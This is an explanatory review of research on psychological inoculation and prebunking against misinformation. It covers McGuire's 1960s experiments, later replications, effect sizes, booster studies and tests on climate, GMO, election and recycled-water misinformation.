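# Inoculation against misinformation and the political distortion of technical topics

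## What is inoculation against misinformation?

Inoculation is a way of making people harder to mislead. A communicator shows people a weak form of a misleading argument they are likely to encounter, together with an answer to it, so that they can resist the full version later. The name comes from vaccination. William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea in the early 1960s while studying persuasion in general. He wanted to know what allows a belief to survive a strong attack.

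### McGuire's experiments

McGuire supposed that people protect their opinions mainly by avoiding counterarguments, and much less by collecting reasons for them. A belief kept this way feels safe but has almost no defences. He compared its holder to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who has never needed to build up resistance.

To test this, he needed beliefs that his participants had rarely heard anyone attack. He called them cultural truisms and took them from health: everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible, see a doctor once a year, and have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, and penicillin has been of great benefit to mankind. Truisms also made the effects of an attack easy to measure, because nearly everyone started near the top of the scale and their ratings had plenty of room to fall.

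McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), in *The relative efficacy of various types of prior belief-defense in producing immunity*, compared two ways of defending such beliefs. A supportive defence gave further reasons for the belief, while a refutational defence presented arguments against it and rebutted them. Some beliefs got neither. A few days later, the participants read a strong attack. Beliefs with a refutational defence weakened less than those with a supportive defence or none.

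A follow-up experiment tested whether the protection extended to objections the defence had not answered. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and gave them texts of about 600 words to read and underline. For example, one refutational text defending yearly medical check-ups answered the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack then either developed those same objections at full strength or raised two new ones, such as that check-ups encourage hypochondria. Students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 with no attack and no defence, and 9.94 after an attack on an undefended belief. The averages for students who read a defence before the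 attack were as follows.

| Defence | Attack with the arguments already refuted | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both together | 11.51 | 11.25 |

A refutational text on its own gave nearly complete protection against the arguments it answered but none against new ones. Adding supporting arguments removed most of that difference. Earlier experiments had found that refutation alone also helped against new arguments, but in those the attack came two days or a week after the defence. McGuire suspected that people who have just discovered a weakness in a belief need time to find their own reasons for holding it.

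Before any attack, the supportive text raised the average to 13.48, higher than any other defence, yet it gave the least protection. How convinced people feel just after reading a message is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist a later attack, which matters for anyone who wants to test a campaign cheaply.

McGuire doubted that all of this would carry over to controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a motive to look for support, so he expected supportive texts to work better on them. He thought they might even avoid refutational texts, as unwelcome reminders of the case against their view. He had also tested only one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding text that participants had to read, and he warned against extending the results to arguments from friends.

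Nobody directly repeated the first experiment for some sixty years, until Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) did so in *Sixty Years Later* with 679 students at Dutch universities. They used one truism about antibiotics and one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. This matches the pattern in the original experiment, although for antibiotics alone the difference between inoculation and no treatment was not statistically significant.

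The replication also showed that truisms have become scarce. In a pilot test, McGuire's old truisms averaged between 6.25 and 11.73 points, but a truism should score at least 13. In the main study, Fransen and colleagues had to exclude 188 people who did not believe one or both of the statements firmly enough. The conditions McGuire designed the method for are now hard to find even for health advice, and political disputes are even further from meeting them.

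### The two parts of an inoculation

Current descriptions of the method agree on two components. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) lists them as a forewarning, which tells people that someone may try to mislead them, and a pre-emptive refutation, which presents a weakened version of the misleading material and answers it. The forewarning is meant to create what researchers call threat, the recognition that one's present view is open to attack. Forewarning is the usual way to create threat, but *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* points out that the mere presence of counterarguments can also create it.

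A short prebunk about seat belts might read like this:

An inoculation message about seat belts could begin with a forewarning that readers may come across posts that try to talk them out of wearing one, some of which use frightening stories. The pre-emptive refutation then gives a weakened version of a common argument, that belts are dangerous because they can trap you in a car that is on fire or under water. It answers that very few crashes involve fire or water, and that even in those, a belt improves your chances because you are more likely to be conscious and able to climb out.

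The argument is weak here because it appears in a single sentence between a warning and a rebuttal. The full-strength version might be a video in which a rescuer describes a driver who could not get free.

### Varieties of the method

The seat-belt text is an issue-based inoculation because it deals with a particular claim on one subject. A technique-based inoculation would teach readers to notice a misleading method, in this case treating a rare event as typical, and could use lottery winners or shark attacks as examples. Roozenbeek and colleagues made five technique-based videos, each about a minute and a half long, on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (offering two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and personal attacks. They used fictional, humorous examples, including one from the cartoon series *Family Guy*, so that no political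 camp would feel accused.

The case for teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques is largely practical. Facts are slow to establish and often disputed, new false claims appear all the time, and many of them use the same tricks. Fransen and colleagues object that such training leaves out an essential part of McGuire's treatments, which always concerned the belief under attack and prompted people to build up their own reasons for it. Training in techniques only helps people recognise manipulation, and someone who recognises a message as manipulative may still be persuaded by it. The objection is fair, and it means that success with one type of inoculation is not automatically evidence for the other.

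Inoculations can also be passive or active. People read or watch a prepared refutation in a passive inoculation, while in an active one they produce arguments themselves, by writing or playing a game. The 1961 experiment with Papageorgis already included reading and writing versions, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the results followed the same pattern in each.

The types of inoculation also differ in what the audience already believes. Preventive inoculation is for people who are undecided or who already hold the view the communicator wants to protect. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* describes the standard method this way. Researchers call inoculation "therapeutic" when its audience already holds the mistaken belief. The classic theory has little to offer these people because, as *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through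 an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* notes, it assumes that the starting belief is accurate. In a long-running public controversy, any broad campaign will reach both groups.

Prebunking is any attempt to counter misinformation before people encounter it, and inoculation is its most studied form. Debunking is correcting a claim after people have encountered it. The seat-belt text is a prebunk for someone who has never heard the claim about burning cars, and a debunk for someone who watched the video yesterday. Corrections don't reach many of the people who saw the original claim, and some of the people they do reach don't believe them. Even people who accept a correction may still be partly influenced by the claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

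A defence given before an attack is not necessarily better than one given after it. McGuire gave half of his defences after the attack, and they worked about as well as those given before. He had predicted that the later defences would work better, because the attack would have shaken people's confidence. The experiment took place in a single two-hour session, so it could not show what happens when a correction arrives a week late.

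Accuracy prompts are a lighter measure than any of these. They are short reminders to consider whether content is true, and they contain no refutation.

### Misinformation, half-truths and discernment

*Persistence of Misinformation* (Zhou and Shen, 2025) defines misinformation as information that is false or inaccurate by the best available evidence, or that nobody can verify, whether or not the person spreading it intends harm. Disinformation is misinformation that its source knows is misleading and spreads for that reason. *Practical barriers to using psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Nurse and Grant, 2026) defines misinformation as any claim that the best expert evidence of the time cannot verify. Taken literally, both definitions would include an honest forecast about a new technology, so they need some care outside settled science.

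They also miss a good deal of misleading content, including half-truths, which mislead although some or all of what they state is literally true. A fact-checker could well confirm the sentence "People have died in burning cars because they could not undo their seat belts," but a reader who stops wearing a belt because of it has been misled. Technique-based research partly allows for half-truths. The manipulative posts that Roozenbeek and colleagues showed to participants were meant to display a technique, so they did not always make untrue claims.

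Discernment is the ability to tell misleading content from sound content. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate a mixture of both and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose a woman rates the trustworthiness of sound posts at 5 out of 7 and of misleading posts at 3, so her discernment is 2. If a training course lowers her ratings to 4 and 2, her discernment is still 2, because she trusts both kinds of post less. A general tendency to judge content false (or true), whatever its quality, is a response bias. If a study reported only the ratings of misleading posts, the course would appear to have worked for her.

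### Where the vaccine analogy holds and where it fails

As in vaccination, the recipient meets a weakened form of the threat and prepares a defence before facing the full-strength version. Protection is partial and can fade, as with many vaccines. In McGuire's follow-up experiment, under every defence he tried, average belief after an attack stayed below 12.44, the average for beliefs left untouched. Researchers also use the word "booster" for a later repeat or reminder meant to restore a weakening effect.

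The vaccine analogy fits the recipient less well, because a vaccine works whether or not the patient understands it or likes the doctor, while an inoculation message has to hold people's attention and persuade them. Medicine also offers little parallel to technique-based inoculation, which aims to protect people against misleading messages on any subject. Its proponents have called it "broad-spectrum", a term doctors use for antibiotics.

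The most serious difference is that a virus is harmful no matter who identifies it, whereas an argument against a belief may be correct. For example, the students who resisted McGuire's attacks on the truism about yearly chest X-rays were holding on to advice that health authorities later dropped for the general population. The procedure protects whatever belief the experimenter selects, and the psychology behind it can't be used to judge whether that belief deserves protection.

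### The evidence before online misinformation

By 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains had enough experiments to combine 54 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies. Nurse and Grant report that it found a protective effect on attitudes of d = 0.43. It included none of McGuire's own experiments, because his papers gave too few statistics.

The measure d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual scores spread around the average:

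d = (average of inoculated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that the average inoculated person is more resistant than about 67 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The two groups still overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each, the inoculated person would be the more resistant about 62 times in 100. The replication by Fransen and colleagues found an effect of nearly this size, equal to 0.82 of a point on the 15-point scale. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the effect is useful but far from complete protection.

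That figure compares inoculation with no message at all. In the meta-analysis, inoculation's advantage over a supportive message was about half as large (a d of roughly 0.2), and only about half of the studies made that comparison. The smaller number is the relevant one for a public body choosing between an inoculation and a plain statement of its case. Fransen and colleagues add that many inoculation studies measured attitudes only once, after the attack. These studies cannot distinguish resistance to the attack from a change of opinion that the treatment had already caused.

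Later pooled estimates for related methods suggest that effects of this size are normal. Nurse and Grant cite an effect size (d) of 0.11 for debunking science misinformation and 0.36, on a comparable measure, for refuting scientific misconceptions in advance. The two figures come from different experiments with different topics and outcomes, so the gap between them is weak evidence that acting early works better.

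The studies that Banas and Rains pooled measured resistance to persuasion. Participants read or heard an attack on an attitude they held, and scored well if that attitude changed little. Someone who refused to listen to any argument, sound or unsound, would have scored very highly. That measure was reasonable for McGuire's question, but researchers who later applied inoculation to misinformation, first on climate change and then online more generally, also needed to know whether people could tell good content from bad. Studies of training that teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques, such as the online game Bad News, have therefore used a statistical method called signal detection to separate this discernment from response bias, a general tendency to trust or distrust content.

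## How does an inoculation produce resistance, and how long does it last?

The classic explanation is that inoculation motivates people to defend a view and shows them how. Suppose a driver who has always worn a seat belt reads the prebunk about burning cars. She learns that people may try to talk her out of the habit, and she notices that she could not have answered them. This sense that her view is vulnerable, called felt threat, motivates her to defend it. The message has shown her how to answer one objection, so she practises on another, such as the claim that belts break ribs. When she later sees the rescuer's video, she has answers ready, including some she came up with herself.

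A newer, simpler explanation is that she resists the video because she remembers what the prebunk told her about crashes, and her resistance fades as she forgets it.

Both explanations could be partly true, but they imply different reminders for a campaign. A reminder should renew the warning if threat drives resistance, or go over the facts again if memory does.

### Felt threat and motivation

For decades, researchers called threat essential to inoculation without examining it closely. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, reports that they did not measure it consistently until the late 1980s. Since then, they have repeatedly found that inoculation messages raise felt threat, though never beyond a moderate level. When a message contains both a forewarning and a refutation, both contribute to the threat, but most of it comes from the forewarning.

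The evidence that threat then produces resistance is much weaker. In the 2010 meta-analysis, greater threat did not lead to significantly greater resistance. Compton interprets this as a threshold effect, in which people need enough threat to start defending their view and any more adds nothing. That may be right, but it is hard to test because nearly all inoculation messages produce about the same moderate amount of threat.

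An inoculation message can also raise threat without producing resistance. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested messages meant to protect people's New Year resolutions against the usual temptations to give up. The messages raised threat as intended, but the inoculated participants were no more resistant than people who had received no message, whether in their attitude to the resolution, their confidence or their intention to keep it.

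The questionnaire may be part of the problem. On the traditional scale, people rate how dangerous or intimidating an attack on their view seems, which is close to rating their fear. Newer research distinguishes this apprehension from motivational threat, the wish to do something about the attack, and Compton thinks motivational threat fits the theory better. But the results are mixed. In an experiment with 1,150 American adults on disinformation about COVID-19 and genetically modified organisms, apprehension mattered for resistance but motivational threat did not.

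This evidence gives communicators no reason to make their warnings more alarming. Compton describes one experiment in which a more strongly worded forewarning made people more certain of their attitude but didn't make them feel more threatened. In another, messages with extra threat were worse at reducing reactance, the irritation people feel when they think someone is trying to restrict their freedom.

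### Practice in counterarguing

Compton reports some evidence that inoculated people think and talk more about the issue. In one experiment, higher threat was associated with more conversations and more conversation partners. The researchers found no sign that people talked because they wanted reassurance, although theorists had expected that motive.

It is harder to show that counterarguing causes the resistance. If researchers ask for counterarguments right after the inoculation, some of the answers may be objections to the inoculation itself. If they ask after the attack, people who have already rejected the attack will find more faults in it. To separate cause from consequence, an experiment would have to prevent some participants from counterarguing or make them do more of it.

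The sequence also assumes that the recipient starts on the communicator's side. Compton notes that someone who holds the opposite view finds the objections in the message reassuring and the refutations threatening. Yet Ivanov, Rains and colleagues, in *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation*, build on their earlier finding that inoculation messages changed the attitudes of people who began neutral or opposed, and then protected the new attitudes. These people cannot have been defending a belief they already held.

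### Does the warning do any work?

*Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) notes that an inoculation does not need an explicit warning. It remained unclear whether including one adds anything. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, after two experiments on false claims of election fraud.

The researchers ran their first experiment in the United States with 3,772 people in the weeks before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read a prebunk consisting of an introductory article titled "Beware of False Rumors You May Hear about the 2022 Election" and four short articles adapted from the website of the federal cybersecurity agency. Each short article began with a forewarning that politically motivated groups were using misleading tactics, then presented a rumour alongside the facts, such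 as how officials protect postal ballots. A second group read about Republican judges and officials who had affirmed Joe Biden's 2020 victory. A third read about unrelated subjects, such as sauces and hiking.

Among participants who read unrelated articles, 71.8 per cent said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4 per cent of those who read the prebunk and 76.1 per cent of those who read the Republican statements. Among Republicans alone, the figures were 32.5, 38.5 and 43.8 per cent. The prebunk still reduced belief in fraud in 2020 when the researchers questioned participants again in December, whereas nearly all the effects of the Republican statements were too small to detect by then.

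The second experiment took place in Brazil in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The 2,949 participants came from an online panel that was more educated and affluent than the country overall. The prebunk used material from Brazil's electoral court and improved every outcome the researchers measured. Confidence in the 2022 election was 56.6 per cent in the comparison group and 63.4 per cent after the prebunk. The share who thought false statements about the election were accurate fell from 29.4 to 23.6 per cent.

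For the third experiment, Carey and colleagues returned to 2,030 of the American participants in January 2023. Some read a new prebunk with a forewarning, some read it without, and the rest read unrelated articles. The prebunk had a statistically significant effect on five of six measures of confidence and perceived fraud when it came without the forewarning, and on none of them when the forewarning was included. Both versions reduced belief in the false statements, from 19.5 per cent in the comparison group to 12.3 per cent with the forewarning and 10.6 per cent without it.

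It is safer to conclude that the forewarning added no benefit Carey and colleagues could detect than that it ruined the prebunk. An effect that just reaches statistical significance can be almost the same size as one that just misses it, and when they directly compared the prebunk with and without the warning, they found a reliable difference on only one of the six measures. The share of people who were confident in the 2024 election was slightly higher in the forewarned group, at 86.4 per cent against 85.5.

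Republicans were an exception. The prebunk reduced their belief in false statements from 41.3 to 19.7 per cent without the forewarning, but only to 24.4 per cent with it, a statistically significant difference. Carey and colleagues suggest that the warning made Republicans suspicious because most of them regard fact-checkers as partisan. The people a campaign most needs to reach may well hear a sentence about "politically-motivated groups" as an accusation.

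Carey and colleagues attribute the prebunk's success to its new factual information. This explanation fits the memory account but does not refute the theory of threat. Both versions presented rumours and answered them, which can create threat without a forewarning, and the researchers did not measure whether participants felt threatened. The version without a forewarning also lacked the introductory article, so the experiment did not test the forewarning's effect separately.

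For ethical reasons, the researchers also never exposed anyone to an uncorrected attack. They assumed most participants had already heard claims of fraud, and measured what they believed after reading the articles. A forewarning might still help someone who encounters a persuasive falsehood a week later, which is the situation McGuire designed it for.

### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2010 meta-analysis, protection was about equal immediately after inoculation and after a moderate delay, which did not support McGuire's idea that resistance needs time to develop. Protection declined after about two weeks.

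In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tracked the decline more closely in five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. In the first, participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, saw a misleading petition, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. In the second, participants played Bad News, an online game in which players spread made-up disinformation to learn its techniques, and then rated how reliable misleading posts were. In the other three, participants watched a short video on emotionally manipulative language and were then tested on whether they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

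Some participants received a booster about nine days after the original treatment. The table shows effect sizes (d) relative to an untreated group. The video figures come from the fifth experiment.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
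| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, its size after t days is

d(t) = d(0) × e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed of the decline. A fall from 0.74 to 0.38 in eight days gives a k of about 0.08, and at that rate only 0.07 would remain on day 29. Maertens and colleagues measured 0.28. The loss was therefore fast at first and slower later, as it is when people forget a list of words. This is only a rough picture, because it rests on three points from separate groups, and the true value on day 29 could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.47.

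The results for video are harder to interpret. Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, but in their fifth experiment it was still present after 29 days without a booster. One difference is that viewers in that experiment had also taken the rating test straight after the video. Practice on a test can work as a booster, which is why the researchers used separate groups for each date in several of the other experiments.

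Many participants also dropped out by the 29-day test: 48 per cent of those due to return in the text experiment, 47 per cent in the game experiment and 60 per cent in the fifth experiment. Dropout differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so it probably did not create the effects, but it does limit whom the results describe. The people who completed the fifth experiment were 53 years old on average, compared with 46 in the other two video experiments, and they had come back for two follow-up sessions. People who see a video once, between other videos, will probably remember less of it.

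### Memory against motivation

The fifth experiment was also designed to separate the two explanations. Everyone in the treated groups first saw the same 30-second video. Nine days later, one group watched it again. Another saw a threat booster, which had emotional music and a warning about manipulative content but explained nothing. A third saw a memory booster, which explained the techniques again without the music or the warning. The last group saw an unrelated video.

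| Second video | Gain in recall score over one viewing | Effect on telling posts apart after 29 days (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | – | 0.23 |
| Threat booster | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Memory booster | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The memory booster worked best, while the threat booster made little difference. None of the boosters in the five experiments, including the threat booster, raised people's motivation to resist misinformation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main reason resistance lasts, and that motivation helps mostly by making people learn the material better initially.

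The conclusion is plausible, but one result in the second table is hard to square with it. Watching the original video again improved recall at least as much as the memory booster did, yet it barely improved people's judgement of the posts. If recall were the whole explanation, the two groups should have judged the posts about equally well. The booster may have taught people to apply the lesson more flexibly by presenting it in a new way, or the gap may be partly due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

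In the other formats, too, boosters reliably improve memory, but their effect on resistance is less certain. Repeating the climate text clearly improved people's memory of it, but their estimates after 29 days were not significantly better than those of people who had read it once. A five-minute version of the game also improved memory but did not restore a significant effect on the ratings.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from statistical models showing that people who remembered more also resisted more. The researchers could not assign people to have good memories, and people who pay close attention may both remember more and resist more. In the climate experiment, a connection was almost guaranteed because the treatment included a message about the scientific consensus and the outcome was an estimate of that consensus.

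### Arguments the message did not cover

No campaign can answer every misleading argument in advance, so it matters whether protection carries over to the ones it leaves out. The two explanations make different predictions about this. A driver who has practised counterarguing should be able to answer a new objection to seat belts, such as a video claiming that they injure children, while a driver who only remembers that few crashes involve fire has no answer to it.

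The oldest evidence is mixed on whether inoculation protects against arguments the message did not answer. In McGuire's follow-up experiment, a refutation alone gave no protection against new arguments. But the 2010 meta-analysis found that, on average, messages protected equally well whether or not they had answered the arguments in the later attack. This is reasonable support for carry-over to other arguments on the same issue, and the best evidence that inoculation involves more than recalling a particular answer. The average does not show which kinds of new argument remain persuasive despite inoculation.

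People can also apply the facts they learn to related questions, without any skill in debate. The first American prebunk by Carey and colleagues described safeguards for the 2022 election, but it also raised confidence in the 2020 count. Readers could work out that a system that protected ballots in 2022 probably protected them in 2020 too. However, the same prebunk did not reduce the number of seats in the House of Representatives that people expected fraud to decide in 2022, even though that question was much closer to its subject.

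Technique-based inoculation works only if people apply the lesson to new material, because its examples are never the posts they will see later. In the video experiments by Maertens and colleagues, viewers applied a lesson about emotional language to written posts on a range of news stories. The effect was modest, at 0.30 immediately after the video, compared with 0.74 for the text on a single claim.

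The effects of broader inoculations may also fade faster. Maertens and colleagues suggest that a specific fact is easier to remember, and that people more readily recognise the attack it answers. Their experiments cannot show whether this explanation is correct, because the climate text differed from the game and the videos in topic and outcome measure as well as in breadth. They cite an earlier study in which the effect of a text about techniques faded faster than that of a game about techniques, which suggests that the text format alone does not explain why the climate text's effect lasted.

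### When to repeat a message, and what to repeat

If resistance follows the forgetting curve, a single message months before a vote will have lost most of its effect by the time misleading advertisements appear. Much of the early loss would have happened by the time of a first repeat after a week or two, and a repeat just before the advertisements are expected would matter more than one in a quiet period. This timetable is partly guesswork. Maertens and colleagues tested only one booster at one interval, and they expected several to flatten the curve because of general research on memory. Some effects may also last much longer than those they found, since a field test on Instagram still detected an effect after five months.

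The evidence on what a reminder should contain is firmer. It should explain the point again, but it can leave out the warning, which added no detectable benefit in the American election experiment or as a booster. It can also be short, because the 30-second video worked as well as the nearly two-minute version. A second message about seat belts, for example, could omit the warning about people trying to mislead you and just give the facts about fire and water. A new example would probably work better than repeating the same one, and a quick question at the end would make people recall the answer themselves.

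A campaign also has to track which arguments are circulating. Once opponents of seat belts switch from arguments about burning cars to arguments about injured children, repeating the old answer will mainly help people remember that answer, so the next message should address the new claim.

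## Can people be protected against a distortion of one technical question?

A prebunk against one known claim is the easiest kind to test, because researchers can choose both the attack and the answer to it. Many have studied climate change, where much of the public argument concerns one fact, that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet. Someone who wants to delay climate policy does not have to refute the science if people believe scientists are still divided.

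### The climate experiments of 2017

Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked roughly 2,000 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, once before reading anything and again afterwards. One message gave the figure as 97 per cent. The misinformation was a real petition whose organisers claim that more than 31,000 American scientists reject the idea of dangerous man-made warming.

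Some participants read an inoculation between the two. A general version warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, and repeated that scientists hardly disagree. A detailed version added facts about the petition. Its listed signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, fewer than 1 per cent of the signatories had a background in climate science, and 31,000 people are a tiny share of all Americans with a science degree.

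| What participants read | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consensus message only | +20 |
| Petition only | −9 |
| Consensus message, then petition | about 0 |
| Consensus message, general inoculation, petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, detailed inoculation, petition | +13 |

Without an inoculation, the petition almost completely cancelled the effect of the consensus message. The general inoculation preserved about a third of that effect and the detailed one about two-thirds, with similar results among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The extra facts in the detailed inoculation therefore helped at least as much as the warning, which fits the later election experiments by Carey and colleagues.

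However, the outcome was close to a memory test, because people read the figure of 97 per cent and gave a percentage a few minutes later. Someone could remember the figure and still doubt that warming is dangerous, or oppose a carbon tax.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) tested inoculations that explained how a misleading argument works without rebutting it. In one experiment, participants read a news article with false balance, which gave a few dissenting scientists as much space as the mainstream. Unprotected readers lowered their estimates of the scientific consensus, and strong supporters of the free market lowered theirs the most. Explaining false balance beforehand prevented this drop, and so did stating the consensus.

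The other experiment also used the petition. Its inoculation explained the tactic of using fake experts, people who look knowledgeable but lack expertise in the subject, through an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for Lucky Strike. Readers then learned that the same tactic was being used against climate science, but the inoculation did not discuss the petition. Among people who had not read the inoculation, the petition made free-market supporters less willing to accept human-caused warming and people with little enthusiasm for the free market more willing. The inoculation neutralised this polarising effect.

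That result matters for anyone who can't predict the exact wording of the next attack. It also shows how an average can mislead. If a distortion moves two groups in opposite directions, the average for the whole sample may hardly change, and an inoculation that works on both groups may seem to have done nothing.

### Technologies on which opinion is still forming

Most Americans had heard a good deal about climate change by 2017, and many had chosen a side. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), Toby Bolsen and James Druckman studied two energy technologies that were newer to the public. One was fracking, which releases gas and oil from rock by injecting fluid at high pressure. The other was carbon nanotubes, which hardly anyone has a long-standing opinion about. These are microscopic cylinders of carbon that engineers hope to use in solar cells and batteries.

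Unlike the climate petition, the attack in these experiments made no false claim about the technology. Bolsen and Druckman define the politicisation of science as emphasising its inherent uncertainty to cast doubt on whether a consensus exists. In their politicising message, they told participants, in effect, that politics influences nearly all scientific work, so it was hard to know which evidence to believe. This general claim about science and politics is difficult to refute, and it can be applied to any technical subject by someone who knows nothing about that subject.

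Bolsen and Druckman assigned people from nationally representative samples to different combinations of messages. Some read only that scientists broadly agreed on the technology's benefits. Others read this along with the politicising message. Another group first read a warning to dismiss claims that politics had made the evidence unreliable, and another read similar advice afterwards, as a correction. Bolsen and Druckman also varied whether participants had a reason to form an accurate opinion or to defend the one they already held.

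Politicisation undid the effect of the consensus information. The warning was effective at preventing this. The correction also worked, but less well, and mainly among people who had been given a reason to be accurate. This may be because the attack was aimed at the evidence in general. Once readers have decided that politics contaminates nanotube research, they have little reason to believe a correction based on it. A warning reaches them while they still trust the research.

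This is the closest precedent for a technical policy question that the public is undecided about, and the results are encouraging for acting early. However, the experiments measured opinions in the same session, so they don't show whether a warning still works when people read it weeks before the attack. The experimenters also assumed there was a consensus worth protecting. That was doubtful for fracking, since researchers at the time were still arguing about methane leaks and the risk to groundwater. Where experts genuinely disagree, a communicator has no consensus to defend, and telling people to dismiss talk of uncertainty would mislead them.

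### Experiments that found little protection

The largest test of protection against climate disinformation found almost no evidence that any of the six treatments it tried protected people. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Tobia Spampatti, Ulf Hahnel and colleagues (2024) gave 6,816 people one of these short treatments or none, and then a series of real misleading statements about climate science and climate policy. The statements lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, made people feel worse about climate action by 0.33, and reduced the effort they put into a task with environmental benefits by 0.24.

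The treatments covered the scientific consensus, trust in climate scientists, openness about the pros and cons of climate policy, the moral case for action, the importance of accuracy, and positive emotions. Each addressed a general reason why people accept or reject science, and none gave a point-by-point answer to the statements that followed. Some would hardly count as inoculations in McGuire's sense. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against broad preparation of this kind, but much weaker evidence against refuting a claim in advance.

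An experiment at Dartmouth College is harder to dismiss, because its inoculation was adapted from the tobacco text by Cook and colleagues. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues added a paragraph on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), so that one text covered both climate change and the safety of modified food. They recruited 3,059 people in the United States in May 2023 and kept 3,007 in the final sample, with almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half read the inoculation and half read an article about an airline.

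Participants then saw four headlines on each subject. Two quoted real experts, such as climate scientists at Stanford, and two quoted unsuitable ones, such as a farmer or Americans with university degrees in science. Participants said which headlines they would click on and how accurate they thought each was, then read a misleading petition about either climate change or GMOs. Those who read the GMO petition served as the comparison group for beliefs about climate, and vice versa.

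| | Climate change | GMO safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a headline with real experts, not inoculated | 63.6% | 57.3% |
| Chose a headline with real experts, inoculated | 73.4% | 61.3% |
| Effect of the petition on accuracy of beliefs, not inoculated (4-point scale) | −0.087 | −0.115 |
| Effect of the petition on accuracy of beliefs, inoculated (4-point scale) | −0.054 | −0.064 |

The inoculation clearly changed what people wanted to read, nearly all of it by making them avoid the bad headlines. Interest in the good ones barely rose, and for one it fell. Inoculated participants were slightly less inclined to click on or believe a report that 90 Nobel laureates considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suspect that participants took the laureates for another group of fake experts. That mistake would be understandable, since the lesson had taught them to check whether experts work in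 the right field, and the laureates came from physics, chemistry and medicine.

But the petition still misled people once they had read it. The inoculated groups lost somewhat less accuracy than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant on either subject. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation.

The petition shifted beliefs by only about a tenth of a point, so there was little harm to prevent. The inoculation reduced that shift by an estimated 0.033 points for climate and 0.051 for GMOs, or roughly two-fifths in each case. Judging by the standard errors, the true reduction for climate could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.10, which would be complete protection. The inoculation may therefore protect beliefs fairly well, though the experiment did not confirm that it does.

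Chun and colleagues also describe an earlier German replication of Cook and colleagues' work. It found no effect on climate beliefs except a small one among some free-market supporters. The German researchers noted that climate change divides people less in Germany than in the United States. Many participants already held accurate beliefs, so they were unlikely to make the error that the inoculation was meant to prevent.

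The oldest of these failures concerns recycled drinking water. In 2006, voters in the Australian city of Toowoomba rejected a plan to add purified recycled water to their drinking supply, after a campaign that emphasized its origin as sewage. Byron Kemp, Melanie Randle and colleagues (2012), in *Community acceptance of recycled water*, tested whether inoculation could protect the public against this type of scare campaign. *Practical barriers to using psychological inoculation against misinformation* reports that they found no inoculating effect. Disgust may be part of the reason, because a refutation can convince someone that the water is clean without making them want to drink it.

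### Why the results differ

How closely the prebunk matches the attack seems to matter most. The best result on climate came from a text that discussed the petition people were about to read. Cook and colleagues explained only a tactic, but it was the one the petition relied on. Spampatti and colleagues used general preparation against many different statements, and it failed. A close match cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the 2010 meta-analysis inoculations protected people about equally well against arguments the inoculation had answered and arguments it had not.

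The Dartmouth experiment does not fit neatly either. Its inoculation covered the right tactic, and 93 per cent of those who read it could name the tactic at the end of the study. They also used the lesson when they judged headlines. Chun and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that adding a second subject had diluted the text.

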